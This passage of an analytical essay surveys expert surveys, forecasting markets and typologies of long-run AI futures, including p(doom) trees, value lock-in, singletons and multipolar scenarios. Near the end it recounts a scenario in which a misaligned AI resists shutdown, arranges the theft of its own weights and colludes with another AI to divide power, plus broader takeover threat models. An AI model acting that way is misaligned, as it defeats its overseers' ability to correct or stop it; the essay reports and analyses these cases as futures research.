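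Critics of the 2023 survey have objected to its questions and its sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, complains that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and that some assume high-level machine intelligence will be built.

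He is right about the five-step question, which assumes such machines will exist. Someone who answers 5% for an extremely bad outcome but sees only a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist would put the overall risk from them at 3%. But this assumption doesn't explain the survey's headline result, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include it and their medians were the same or higher.

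In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They think this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and reveals little about their uncertainty or diversity. They also note that the survey belongs to a series from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, conducted in the summer of 2024 with 4,260 respondents in the final dataset, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

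Their open question has an advantage over the five steps because it doesn't suggest answers to respondents. But the 3% doesn't contradict the median of 5%. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. It also isn't quite fair to say, as they do, that the earlier survey left no room for other concerns, because it asked about eleven, including misinformation, bias and inequality. Half of the respondents saw questions about such everyday harms before any mention of extinction.

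In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the combination of answers harder to accept. Many respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, yet misinformation attracted more concern than AI systems with the wrong goals. Mowshowitz writes that a 10% chance of extinction would, and does, cause him extreme concern. Either many respondents hadn't thought through what their percentages implied, or they based their concern on what was likely to happen soon.

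Surveys that ask about mood are easier to answer but even less informative. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". A respondent who expects a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of paradise could honestly choose "somewhat optimistic".

### The dispute over sampling

The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more willing to answer. Self-selected groups can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the first extinction question, three times the researchers' mean. The wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, so self-selection may not explain the whole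 difference.

In her reply, Grace argues that a similar effect is unlikely in her survey:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and offered payment.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so respondents did not walk out when extinction came up.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
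- Respondents who had given those effects little or very little thought had the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as the whole group.

The last point is the strongest, since people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to have joined a survey because of it. She also looked for groups that answered less often. Women took part at about two-thirds of the normal rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia were also under-represented. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so having too few of them biased the results in the opposite direction, toward lower risk.

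Even with her reply, the exact median remains uncertain. On the five-step question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, so a modest difference between the two groups would be enough. But the median could then be 3% or 4%, which would still be alarming for an extremely bad outcome. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum thread about the results, points out that such bias does less damage to comparisons between questions.

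AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4%) were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who entered any response, so 7.6% is the closer comparison, and AI Impacts' rate is about twice as high rather than four times.

Another objection is that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that if the high estimates came from inexperience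 with small probabilities, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower figures, but theirs were similar or slightly higher.

Grace calls the answers rough estimates and says their main value is to disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her caution is wise, because the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet by the end of 2026 it had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Researchers who misjudged the pace of their own field so badly may do no better at predicting humanity's long-run future, where nobody can check their answers for decades.

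### Forecasts of the five worlds

Unlike surveys, forecasting sites reward people for accuracy. Metaculus, which awards points, and Manifold, a play-money market, have both offered Aaronson and Barak's five worlds as possible answers to a question about the future of AI. These options mix value judgments with factual claims, since Futurama and AI-Dystopia differ mainly in how good they are.

Someone must decide which world has arrived. If by 2050 AI has made most people rich but governments watch everyone, one judge could choose Futurama and another AI-Dystopia. A forecaster must therefore predict the judge's values as well as the state of the world, so two forecasters who expect the same events may give different probabilities.

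A long wait also weakens the incentive to correct a wrong price. Suppose a share in Futurama costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if that world occurs, and a trader is sure the true probability is 30%. On average she will get back one and a half times what she pays. If the question closes in 2050, her expected return is about 1.7% a year. If it closes in 2150, the return is about 0.3% a year, and she won't live to collect it. In either case she would do better to put her money, or her play money, into a question that closes next month. Prices can therefore stay wrong for years.

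A trader can still profit earlier by selling her share, but that profit depends on guessing what other traders will think next month. An impressive new model or a popular article can therefore move the price without changing anyone's considered view of 2050. A large swing within a few months may reflect new evidence about AI, or just a handful of people trading in a market that others ignore.

Traders who bet on Paperclipalypse, the outcome in which humans go extinct, will not be alive to collect if they are right. A trader who wants to profit therefore has no reason to buy shares in it except to resell them. This means a market's price for extinction is likely to be too low, even if every trader is well informed.

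### The expert panel and its 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by using shorter time horizons. It repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question is how AI will compare with other technologies by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expects it to be comparable to a "technology of the century".

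This scale measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good. It therefore avoids the disagreements about value that affect the five steps, but it puts Futurama and AI-Dystopia in the same place. Asking the same people both questions would show whether those who expect the largest changes also expect the worst ones.

Another LEAP question asks which of several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 the real world will most closely resemble. Resemblance to a scenario cannot be measured directly, so the institute will later ask the panel to choose the closest one. For now, panellists forecast what share of the panel will pick each scenario. On average, they expected 23% to pick the one with "rapid" progress.

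The institute's report originally gave this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. For example, a panellist might think there is a 10% chance of plainly rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and a 90% chance of slower progress, in which case one panellist in six would still choose it. She would then forecast that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1/6), although she gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. The forecast share can also be lower than the probability, if many panellists would fail to recognise rapid progress when it came.

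The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute then corrected both the report and the announcement. According to the corrected versions, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The two readings would match only if panellists were certain to agree with one another in 2030. The institute could get closer to an ordinary probability by asking how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

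## Branching pathways instead of end states

A government that learns of a 9% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome still doesn't know when it could act to prevent it. Some writers therefore describe pathways, the sequences of events and branch points that lead to end states. Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* tells one story that splits into two endings at a single decision, and CFG's scenarios have similar paired endings.

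### The case for branches

A scenario tree shows which worlds may follow from decisions people can make, such as whether a company delays a model or a government signs a treaty. Nobody can choose an end state like Tegmark's protector god directly, so the tree includes the decisions that could lead to it.

Trees also separate routes that lead to the same end state but give different warnings. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes several ways in which an AI that had taken control could cause human extinction. If it cared nothing for people, it might immediately divert the energy and materials they need. If its goals included people's comforts but not, for example, the oxygen they breathe, people might live well until the AI discovered how to provide the comforts without the oxygen. If its factories released a slow poison, the danger could build up for decades. Measurements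 of air and water could reveal the poison in time, but only examining the AI's goals could reveal that they left out oxygen.

Finally, an end state can be coherent even though no route leads to it, and this problem appears only when somebody asks how the world came about. Bostrom considers a world that permanently gives up technological development. To explain why everybody obeys, a writer might suppose that the authorities use mind control, or surveillance that steers how people develop. But these tools could change human life so much that the result would already count as posthuman, rather than as the quiet, low-technology world the writer was describing.

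### The case for end states

A scenario tree doesn't show which outcomes are worth pursuing. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no vision of how people could live well alongside advanced AI, and that he himself had no clue what a good society with advanced AI would look like. Someone who shares his uncertainty could know every branch point in the tree and still not know which branch to prefer.

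End states also depend less on guesses about events. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and Alexander considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. But an end state can be likely even when every route to it is unlikely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes.

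Bostrom's technological completion conjecture offers a stronger reason to think that routes may not matter. It holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Early funding decisions would then affect only when a capability arrives. However, Bostrom accepts that how people use their capabilities may depend on the order in which they obtain them, and on the laws and cultures of the time. A democratic world and a tyranny could therefore end up with the same capabilities. The conjecture supports going straight to end states when asking what people will be able to do, but offers little support for doing so when asking who will be in charge.

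### The p(doom) tree

"p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster, usually one caused by AI. Growiec and Prettner break it down into four questions about transformative AI. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines, without help, do every economically valuable task better than humans.

1. Does transformative AI arrive within a chosen period? The probability is p₁.
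2. If it arrives, does it take over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere? The probability is p₂.
3. If it takes over, are its goals misaligned with the long-run flourishing of humanity? The probability is p₃.
4. If its goals are aligned at first, is it "non-corrigible", meaning that it can't correct them as circumstances change? The probability is p₄.

Alignment researchers usually call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it. After a takeover people no longer can, so Growiec and Prettner's fourth question is about whether the AI corrects itself. Two of the routes through the tree end in doom, which gives the formula:

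p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner give nine sets of illustrative values, chosen to come close to well-known people's estimates of p(doom). The set that matches the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 50% has p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.9, p₃ = 0.4 and p₄ = 0.6. Hinton gave only the total, and Growiec and Prettner chose the four components themselves. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the probability of the leaf at its end.

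| Leaf | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0.3 | 30.0% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | 0.7 × 0.1 | 7.0% |
| Takeover, misaligned from the start | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 25.2% |
| Takeover, aligned at first, misaligned later | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 22.7% |
| Takeover, aligned and corrigible | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 15.1% |

The two misaligned leaves add up to a p(doom) of 47.9%. This total is most sensitive to the probabilities of arrival and takeover, because the routes to both leaves pass through them. Halving either probability halves p(doom), to 23.9%. Halving the probability of early misalignment lowers p(doom) only to 42.8%, and halving the probability of later misalignment lowers it to 36.5%.

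Early misalignment is the larger of the two leaves that end in doom, at 25.2%, but preventing it would help less than preventing later misalignment. If developers could guarantee that an AI's goals were right at the start, that 25.2% would move on to the fourth question, where 60% of it would still end in doom. The total probability of doom would fall only to 37.8%. Guaranteeing corrigibility would remove the other leaf and bring the total down to 25.2%.

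Different trees can also produce almost the same p(doom). Another of the nine sets has 0.5 for every probability, which gives 19%. A third has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, which gives 20%. Someone who holds the first view thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI won't arrive in the period, while someone who holds the second is certain it will arrive but thinks there is a 70% chance it won't take over. They could give nearly identical answers for "extremely bad" on the five-step survey scale.

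The tree simplifies a great deal. It counts every non-corrigible AI as a disaster, although some might start with goals good enough to serve people well indefinitely. If only half of them went wrong, the total in the worked example would be 36.5%. The tree also treats a world without a takeover as free of existential risk from AI, so a permanent human dictatorship built on obedient machines would count as safe. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the full risk is higher because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse.

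Their most debatable claim is that explosive economic growth requires a takeover. They argue that human decisions would be too slow for a fully automated economy, and that anyone who kept humans in charge of decisions would lose to competitors. If they are right, no stable route leads to runaway growth under human control, even if that end state sounds coherent. But people might set broad aims and leave the rest to machines. Whether that amounts to a takeover depends on whether people could still take the decisions back.

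### How long a world lasts

A snapshot of a world doesn't show how long that world will last. Suppose a peaceful world has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. It would last a thousand years on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 95,000.

Any typology of lasting worlds therefore needs to explain why each one would be stable. A long record of survival is not enough, because a world with a 0.1% risk of ending each year has an 82% chance of lasting two centuries, and its citizens could easily mistake it for a permanent one.

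The calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. A forum comment on this kind of model, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000 implies a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving a million years. Nobody should be that confident of extinction. Suppose planners think there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. Their estimated chance of surviving 10,000 years should then be about 10%, more than two thousand times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the risk is one in a million.

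The risk could also fall over time. Bostrom suggests a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence might be much safer afterwards, because it would have superintelligent planning, colonies in other solar systems, and few dangerous inventions left to make.

Growiec and Prettner model the opposite possibility, in which an AI runs a growing economy and does nothing about the dangers that growth creates. In one version, the extinction risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. Humanity then survives for an average of √(π/(2εg)) years after the takeover, where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk. Nobody knows ε, but if it were 0.001, humanity would last an average of 177 years with growth of 5% a year and 72 years with growth of 30%. Comparing the two worlds' wealth at a single date would favor the faster-growing one, even though humanity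 would die out sooner there on average.

How much duration matters also depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who can choose between ordinary growth without AI risk and growth of 30% a year under AI. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and extra wealth adds less and less to welfare. This planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, but would refuse a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction.

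The two answers are consistent. At that discount rate, everything after the 196th year carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything. If the planner didn't discount the future, no delay would be long enough, because a finite future would always be worth less than an endless one.

### Absorbing states and lock-in

An absorbing state is one that a system can never leave. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* introduces the idea with a model of hospital patients, who can move between healthy and sick but can't return from death. The essay then applies this kind of model to humanity.

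An absorbing state is one that the world can't leave once it enters. The world may be almost sure to end up in one of these states, but what people do on the way affects which. Suppose an unsettled world has a 0.1% chance each year of extinction and a 0.3% chance of entering a good order that never ends. After a thousand years, there is less than a 2% chance that it is still unsettled. In the long run, the chance of extinction is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, and the chance of the good order is 75%. If people halved the yearly risk of extinction, its long-run chance would fall to 14%.

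Extinction is the clearest absorbing state, at least for humans. It would be permanent, but it would not necessarily leave this part of the universe without a civilisation. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would some day settle the region.

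Among worlds that still have a civilisation, the usual candidate for an absorbing state is value lock-in. MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which powerful actors could end up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

Rulers have never managed this, partly because they die and can't determine what their successors will want. The Forethought essay explains how a government that dominated the world could use AI to make a constitution permanent:

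1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts this AI in charge of the state, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

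MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, so lock-in doesn't require a single world power. Rulers might also live forever as software, or design subjects who approve of them. A dictatorship with such subjects wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

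Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made the lock-in argument at much greater length.

A harder problem is that the steps that preserve a constitution also preserve its mistakes. An AI that checks itself against its original goals while the world changes may be non-corrigible in Growiec and Prettner's sense. If nobody knew at the time of lock-in that some kind of growth was dangerous, the AI might never act on the danger, and the supposedly permanent world could end in extinction. The founders could reduce this risk by locking in a method for revising their values, which MacAskill's account allows for. But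 the more freely the method could change those values, the less the founders could know about the world it would produce.

Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree. MacAskill counts a society as locked in even if its rulers could change it, as long as they almost certainly never will. In this looser sense, he expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to disappear this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

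Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book, objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes: an immortal power taking over the world and forbidding all deviation, and competition among many independent groups gradually favouring whichever values spread best. In a tree of scenarios, a takeover has a branch point at which people could stop it, but competition may settle the outcome without anyone making a decision. Preventing this would probably require an authority strong enough to restrain all the competitors, which brings back the danger of a takeover.

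### Typologies of whole trajectories

A scheme can sort futures by the whole course they take rather than by where they end. Bostrom sorts human futures this way into four families, which differ in how long they can last. The chance that humanity has died out can only grow with time. The chance that it has at some point become posthuman also grows, but a posthuman civilisation could later regress.

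A plateau could outlast a cycle of collapses, because complete stasis is at least possible, for instance under a stable government that uses surveillance to preserve itself. A cycle is harder to explain, because its cause must bring down every advanced civilisation without ever wiping out the species.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, propose four different classes:

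- In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is.
- In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events do it serious harm.
- In technological transformation trajectories, breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- In astronomical trajectories, it spreads beyond Earth.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that these classes can overlap. A history would belong to three of them if a new technology caused a catastrophe and the survivors' descendants recovered and settled other planets.

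"Status quo" is also unclear, because it could mean present conditions or present trends. Bostrom calculated in 2007 that if the economy kept growing as it had for the previous fifty years, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100, so continuing a present trend could transform present conditions. Baum and colleagues exclude radical changes in either conditions or trends, and doubt that any status quo could last. At the latest, it would end when the ageing sun makes Earth uninhabitable, in a few hundred million to a few billion years.

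The two typologies differ most over what follows a collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a plausible disaster that humans survive but that makes rebuilding civilisation permanently impossible. Baum and colleagues agree that survivors would probably recover agriculture if they lost it, but tentatively give industry about an even chance of recovering. Industry has arisen independently only once, in Britain, and perhaps only because several unusual conditions coincided there. The most accessible coal and oil are gone, but survivors could use water power, mine the ruins for metal, and learn from the ruins that industry is possible.

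If Baum and colleagues are right, a nuclear war that spared a tenth of humanity might do nearly as much lasting damage as extinction. A list of end states that included only extinction and recovery would leave out a world in which the survivors farm for thousands of years and never rebuild industry.

Trajectories can also show how a delay would affect the long-run outcome. Suppose civilisation doubles in size every century until a fixed date, when the universe no longer allows it to expand. Starting a century late would halve its final size. If it instead grows until it fills the available space, starting late wouldn't change its final size. People who expect the second pattern could take a century to make AI safer and lose little in the long run, while those who expect the first would have more reason to hurry.

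Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because what it should measure depends partly on ethics. Quality of life, unlike population, can fall below zero if experience becomes so bad that people would rather be unconscious. Baum and colleagues suggest that a powerful technology could bring this about, for example through mass enslavement. The graph of such a world would look like that of a successful civilisation turned upside down, and the outcome would be worse the longer that world lasted.

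## One dominant power or many

Whether anyone can choose between good and bad trajectories may depend on how many powers there are. A single dominant power can decide where the world goes. If many powers compete, the world may end up somewhere that none of them wanted. This is the main reason to sort futures by the number of powers first.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Almost everyone ended up with a way of life that most people would probably have rejected if given the choice.

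### The case for counting powers first

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that competition among uploads could produce an advanced economy with nobody conscious to benefit from it. An upload might hire specialised programs to do its arithmetic, handle language and make decisions about its life. The uploads that outsourced most would be the most efficient and would gradually displace the rest. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because music, jokes and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

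Bostrom thinks a country that tried to opt out of this would fail. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth. One devotes everything to growth and grows by 3% a year, while the other subsidises art and leisure and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the second power has less than 1% of their combined wealth.

It is also about 20,000 times richer than when it started, so it hasn't obviously lost. But Bostrom doubts that it could protect its property indefinitely from such a strong neighbour. Even if it could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the neighbour would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. A power that foresaw this might give up its policy long before anyone forced it to.

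A singleton has no competitors, so it could tax outsourcing and subsidise worthwhile lives without falling behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races, or a race into space in which everyone uses up resources to arrive first. He argues that any form of singleton can solve such problems, and that civilisations with this ability may develop very differently from those without it.

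Assadi disagrees that only a singleton could restrain competition. He thinks strong coordination among independent powers could also do so, as could a strong advantage for defence over attack. His example of coordination is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit licences and divide their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved one spot along each day, and enforced the rules themselves. As an example of defence, he suggests that hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea.

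The dispute about coordination is partly about words, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance that can enforce basic laws on its members as a singleton. The islands are a real exception, because each power there could ignore the others and none had to give up what it valued to survive. Competition threatens a power's values only if its rivals can reach it or take resources it would otherwise have used.

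### What a singleton can be

Bostrom's full definition requires a singleton to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory, as well as to prevent threats to its supremacy. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space were within reach. But the definition isn't limited to world governments, dictators and superintelligent machines. It also covers:

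- a single upload enhanced until it can dominate the world
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that everyone else eventually finds it worthwhile to join
- a set of cultures that have all come to hold fundamentally the same values

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable, much like Tegmark's protector god.

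Given this range, a world with a single dominant power, or singleton, could be good or bad, but much depends on that power. When one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system, people can emigrate, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. These corrections don't work against a bad singleton. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

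Bostrom believes that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunters to nation states and international institutions. Assadi points out that no state in that history has ruled the whole world. Even a million-year world government would span only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

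### How one power could pull ahead

A singleton could form by agreement, but most discussion of AI concerns conquest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A country with a few hundred nuclear missiles could devastate its enemies but couldn't stop them from retaliating.

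A power might also have such an advantage and not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of the United States after the Second World War. An American plan that would have secured US dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet side could easily be outvoted on the Security Council, and the result was the Cold War. Bostrom argues that an AI might lack many human inhibitions. For example, most people wouldn't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might.

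*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's progress speeds up and its lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and finally forces everyone else to stop their AI programmes. All three steps assume that the leader can keep its own AI under control.

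The first step depends heavily on the pace of progress. A developer with a one-month lead is about 6% more capable than its rival if capability, however measured, doubles every year, but about 20 times as capable if it doubles every week.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2018, English version 2023) sets a stricter test for a decisive advantage, under which the leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. To meet it, the leader must predict its opponents and their surroundings, and the computation needed for many predictions grows very steeply with the size of the problem. If seeing one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing power, an AI with 20 times its rival's computing power sees only about 1.3 steps further. Takahashi therefore expects a secure advantage to take orders of magnitude more computing power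 than anyone else has.

Distance is another constraint. An AI could gain power by spreading its computers around the planet, but signals between them would take at least 67 milliseconds or so to travel halfway round the Earth at the speed of light, which is a long delay for a fast machine. Separate copies could respond locally, but they might not agree with one another in time.

These constraints make a singleton harder to achieve but don't rule one out. Takahashi allows for a "frozen accident", in which one agent gets ahead by luck and makes its lead permanent before the others catch up. The paper assumes that inventions spread at a constant rate, whereas the dominance doctrine assumes that the leader can pull away before they spread, and this difference explains much of the disagreement.

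Takahashi also separates two kinds of world with many powers. In the "multipolar scenario", a singleton is technically possible, but treaties or rivalry prevent it for now. In the "ecosystem scenario", AIs reach a limit before any can dominate, and they come to depend on one another. Only the ecosystem is secure against a later takeover. A matrix with a single row for "many powers", like the one in the earlier worked example, therefore groups a world that may be temporary with one that could last.

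### Hanson's economy of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) gives the fullest description of a world with many powers. Hanson supposes that people learn to make uploads, which he calls "ems", before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out how ems would live.

Employers can copy good workers, so labour is not scarce and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* puts the number of originals at a few hundred. A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human and works perhaps 12 hours of its subjective day. Many ems are temporary copies that do one task and end or retire within a few hours. Ems live in a few hot, crowded cities, and their economy doubles every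 few weeks.

No single power runs the world Hanson describes, which is populated mostly by ems, or emulated human minds. Shifting coalitions of em clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying. Humans can no longer earn wages, but together they own enough to grow rich quickly, even as their share of the world's wealth falls. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because ems must eventually retire too and would want the law to protect people who no longer work, though they could pass a law that protected only retired ems.

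Hanson and Bostrom start from similar economies of copied minds, but Bostrom fears that nobody conscious will be left, while Hanson expects most ems to find life worth living. They differ mainly over whether anyone can take minds apart. Hanson assumes that brains are too complicated to reorganise beyond a limited set of tweaks, so ems stay recognisably human. Bostrom's uploads can swap and combine mental modules. If engineers in Hanson's world learned to do the same with ems, its fierce competition would push ems towards the future that Bostrom fears.

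It is also unclear whether this world would last. Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson roughly estimates that it would last a year or two, although a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, but accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying if surveillance were good enough. The book is therefore better evidence of what competition might produce than of how long a world with many powers would last.

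### Critch's warning

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a much darker outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story, "The Production Web", has no villain:

1. Companies buy software that automates management. Those that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until together they can make everything they need without outside help.
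3. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Courts can't find any harm to consumers, because goods are plentiful and cheap.
4. People realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, but by then they depend on them too heavily to shut them down.
5. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells the story three times. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate to keep up, but all three end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin.

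If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. Society would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, which he recommends alongside giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction.

The last step of the story is the least convincing. An AI that really served its company's shareholders would try to keep the air breathable for them, including by seeking an agreement with other companies' AIs. Extinction requires either that the AIs' goals drift from their owners' interests or that bargaining fails so badly that every owner dies. But competition could cause such drift. Reviewing every decision slows a company down, so one board after another might stop checking, even though each would like the others to resume.

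### Rivals that bargain into one power

Superhuman AIs might be better than companies at making deals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* with two main changes. The leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists shutdown.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI, Deep-2. It then offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen countries accept. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The aligned American AI, Elara-3, would probably win a war but wants to avoid the deaths. The three agree to divide outer space, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies.

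Each side would have reason to break the deal once it became strong enough. Assadi explains this commitment problem with an example about war. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country could then use its 60% to demand more.

In the scenario, the AIs solve the problem by together designing a more powerful AI, Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the agreement. Most governments think it only enforces an arms control treaty. The world begins with several competing AIs and ends with an enforcer that none of them can overrule, which fits Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton.

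The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected many countries' interests, but ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether this reflects something about the world or only his lack of imagination. But there is a general reason to expect an enforcer, since rivals who can't trust one another can all gain from having one. Building one that nobody has secretly rigged is difficult. Assadi describes a programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

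### Where the line blurs

It isn't always clear when powers have begun to act as one. Assadi can't tell whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when the states were joined in a loose confederation. A worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify, and it might shift back and forth between being one power and several without any dramatic event.

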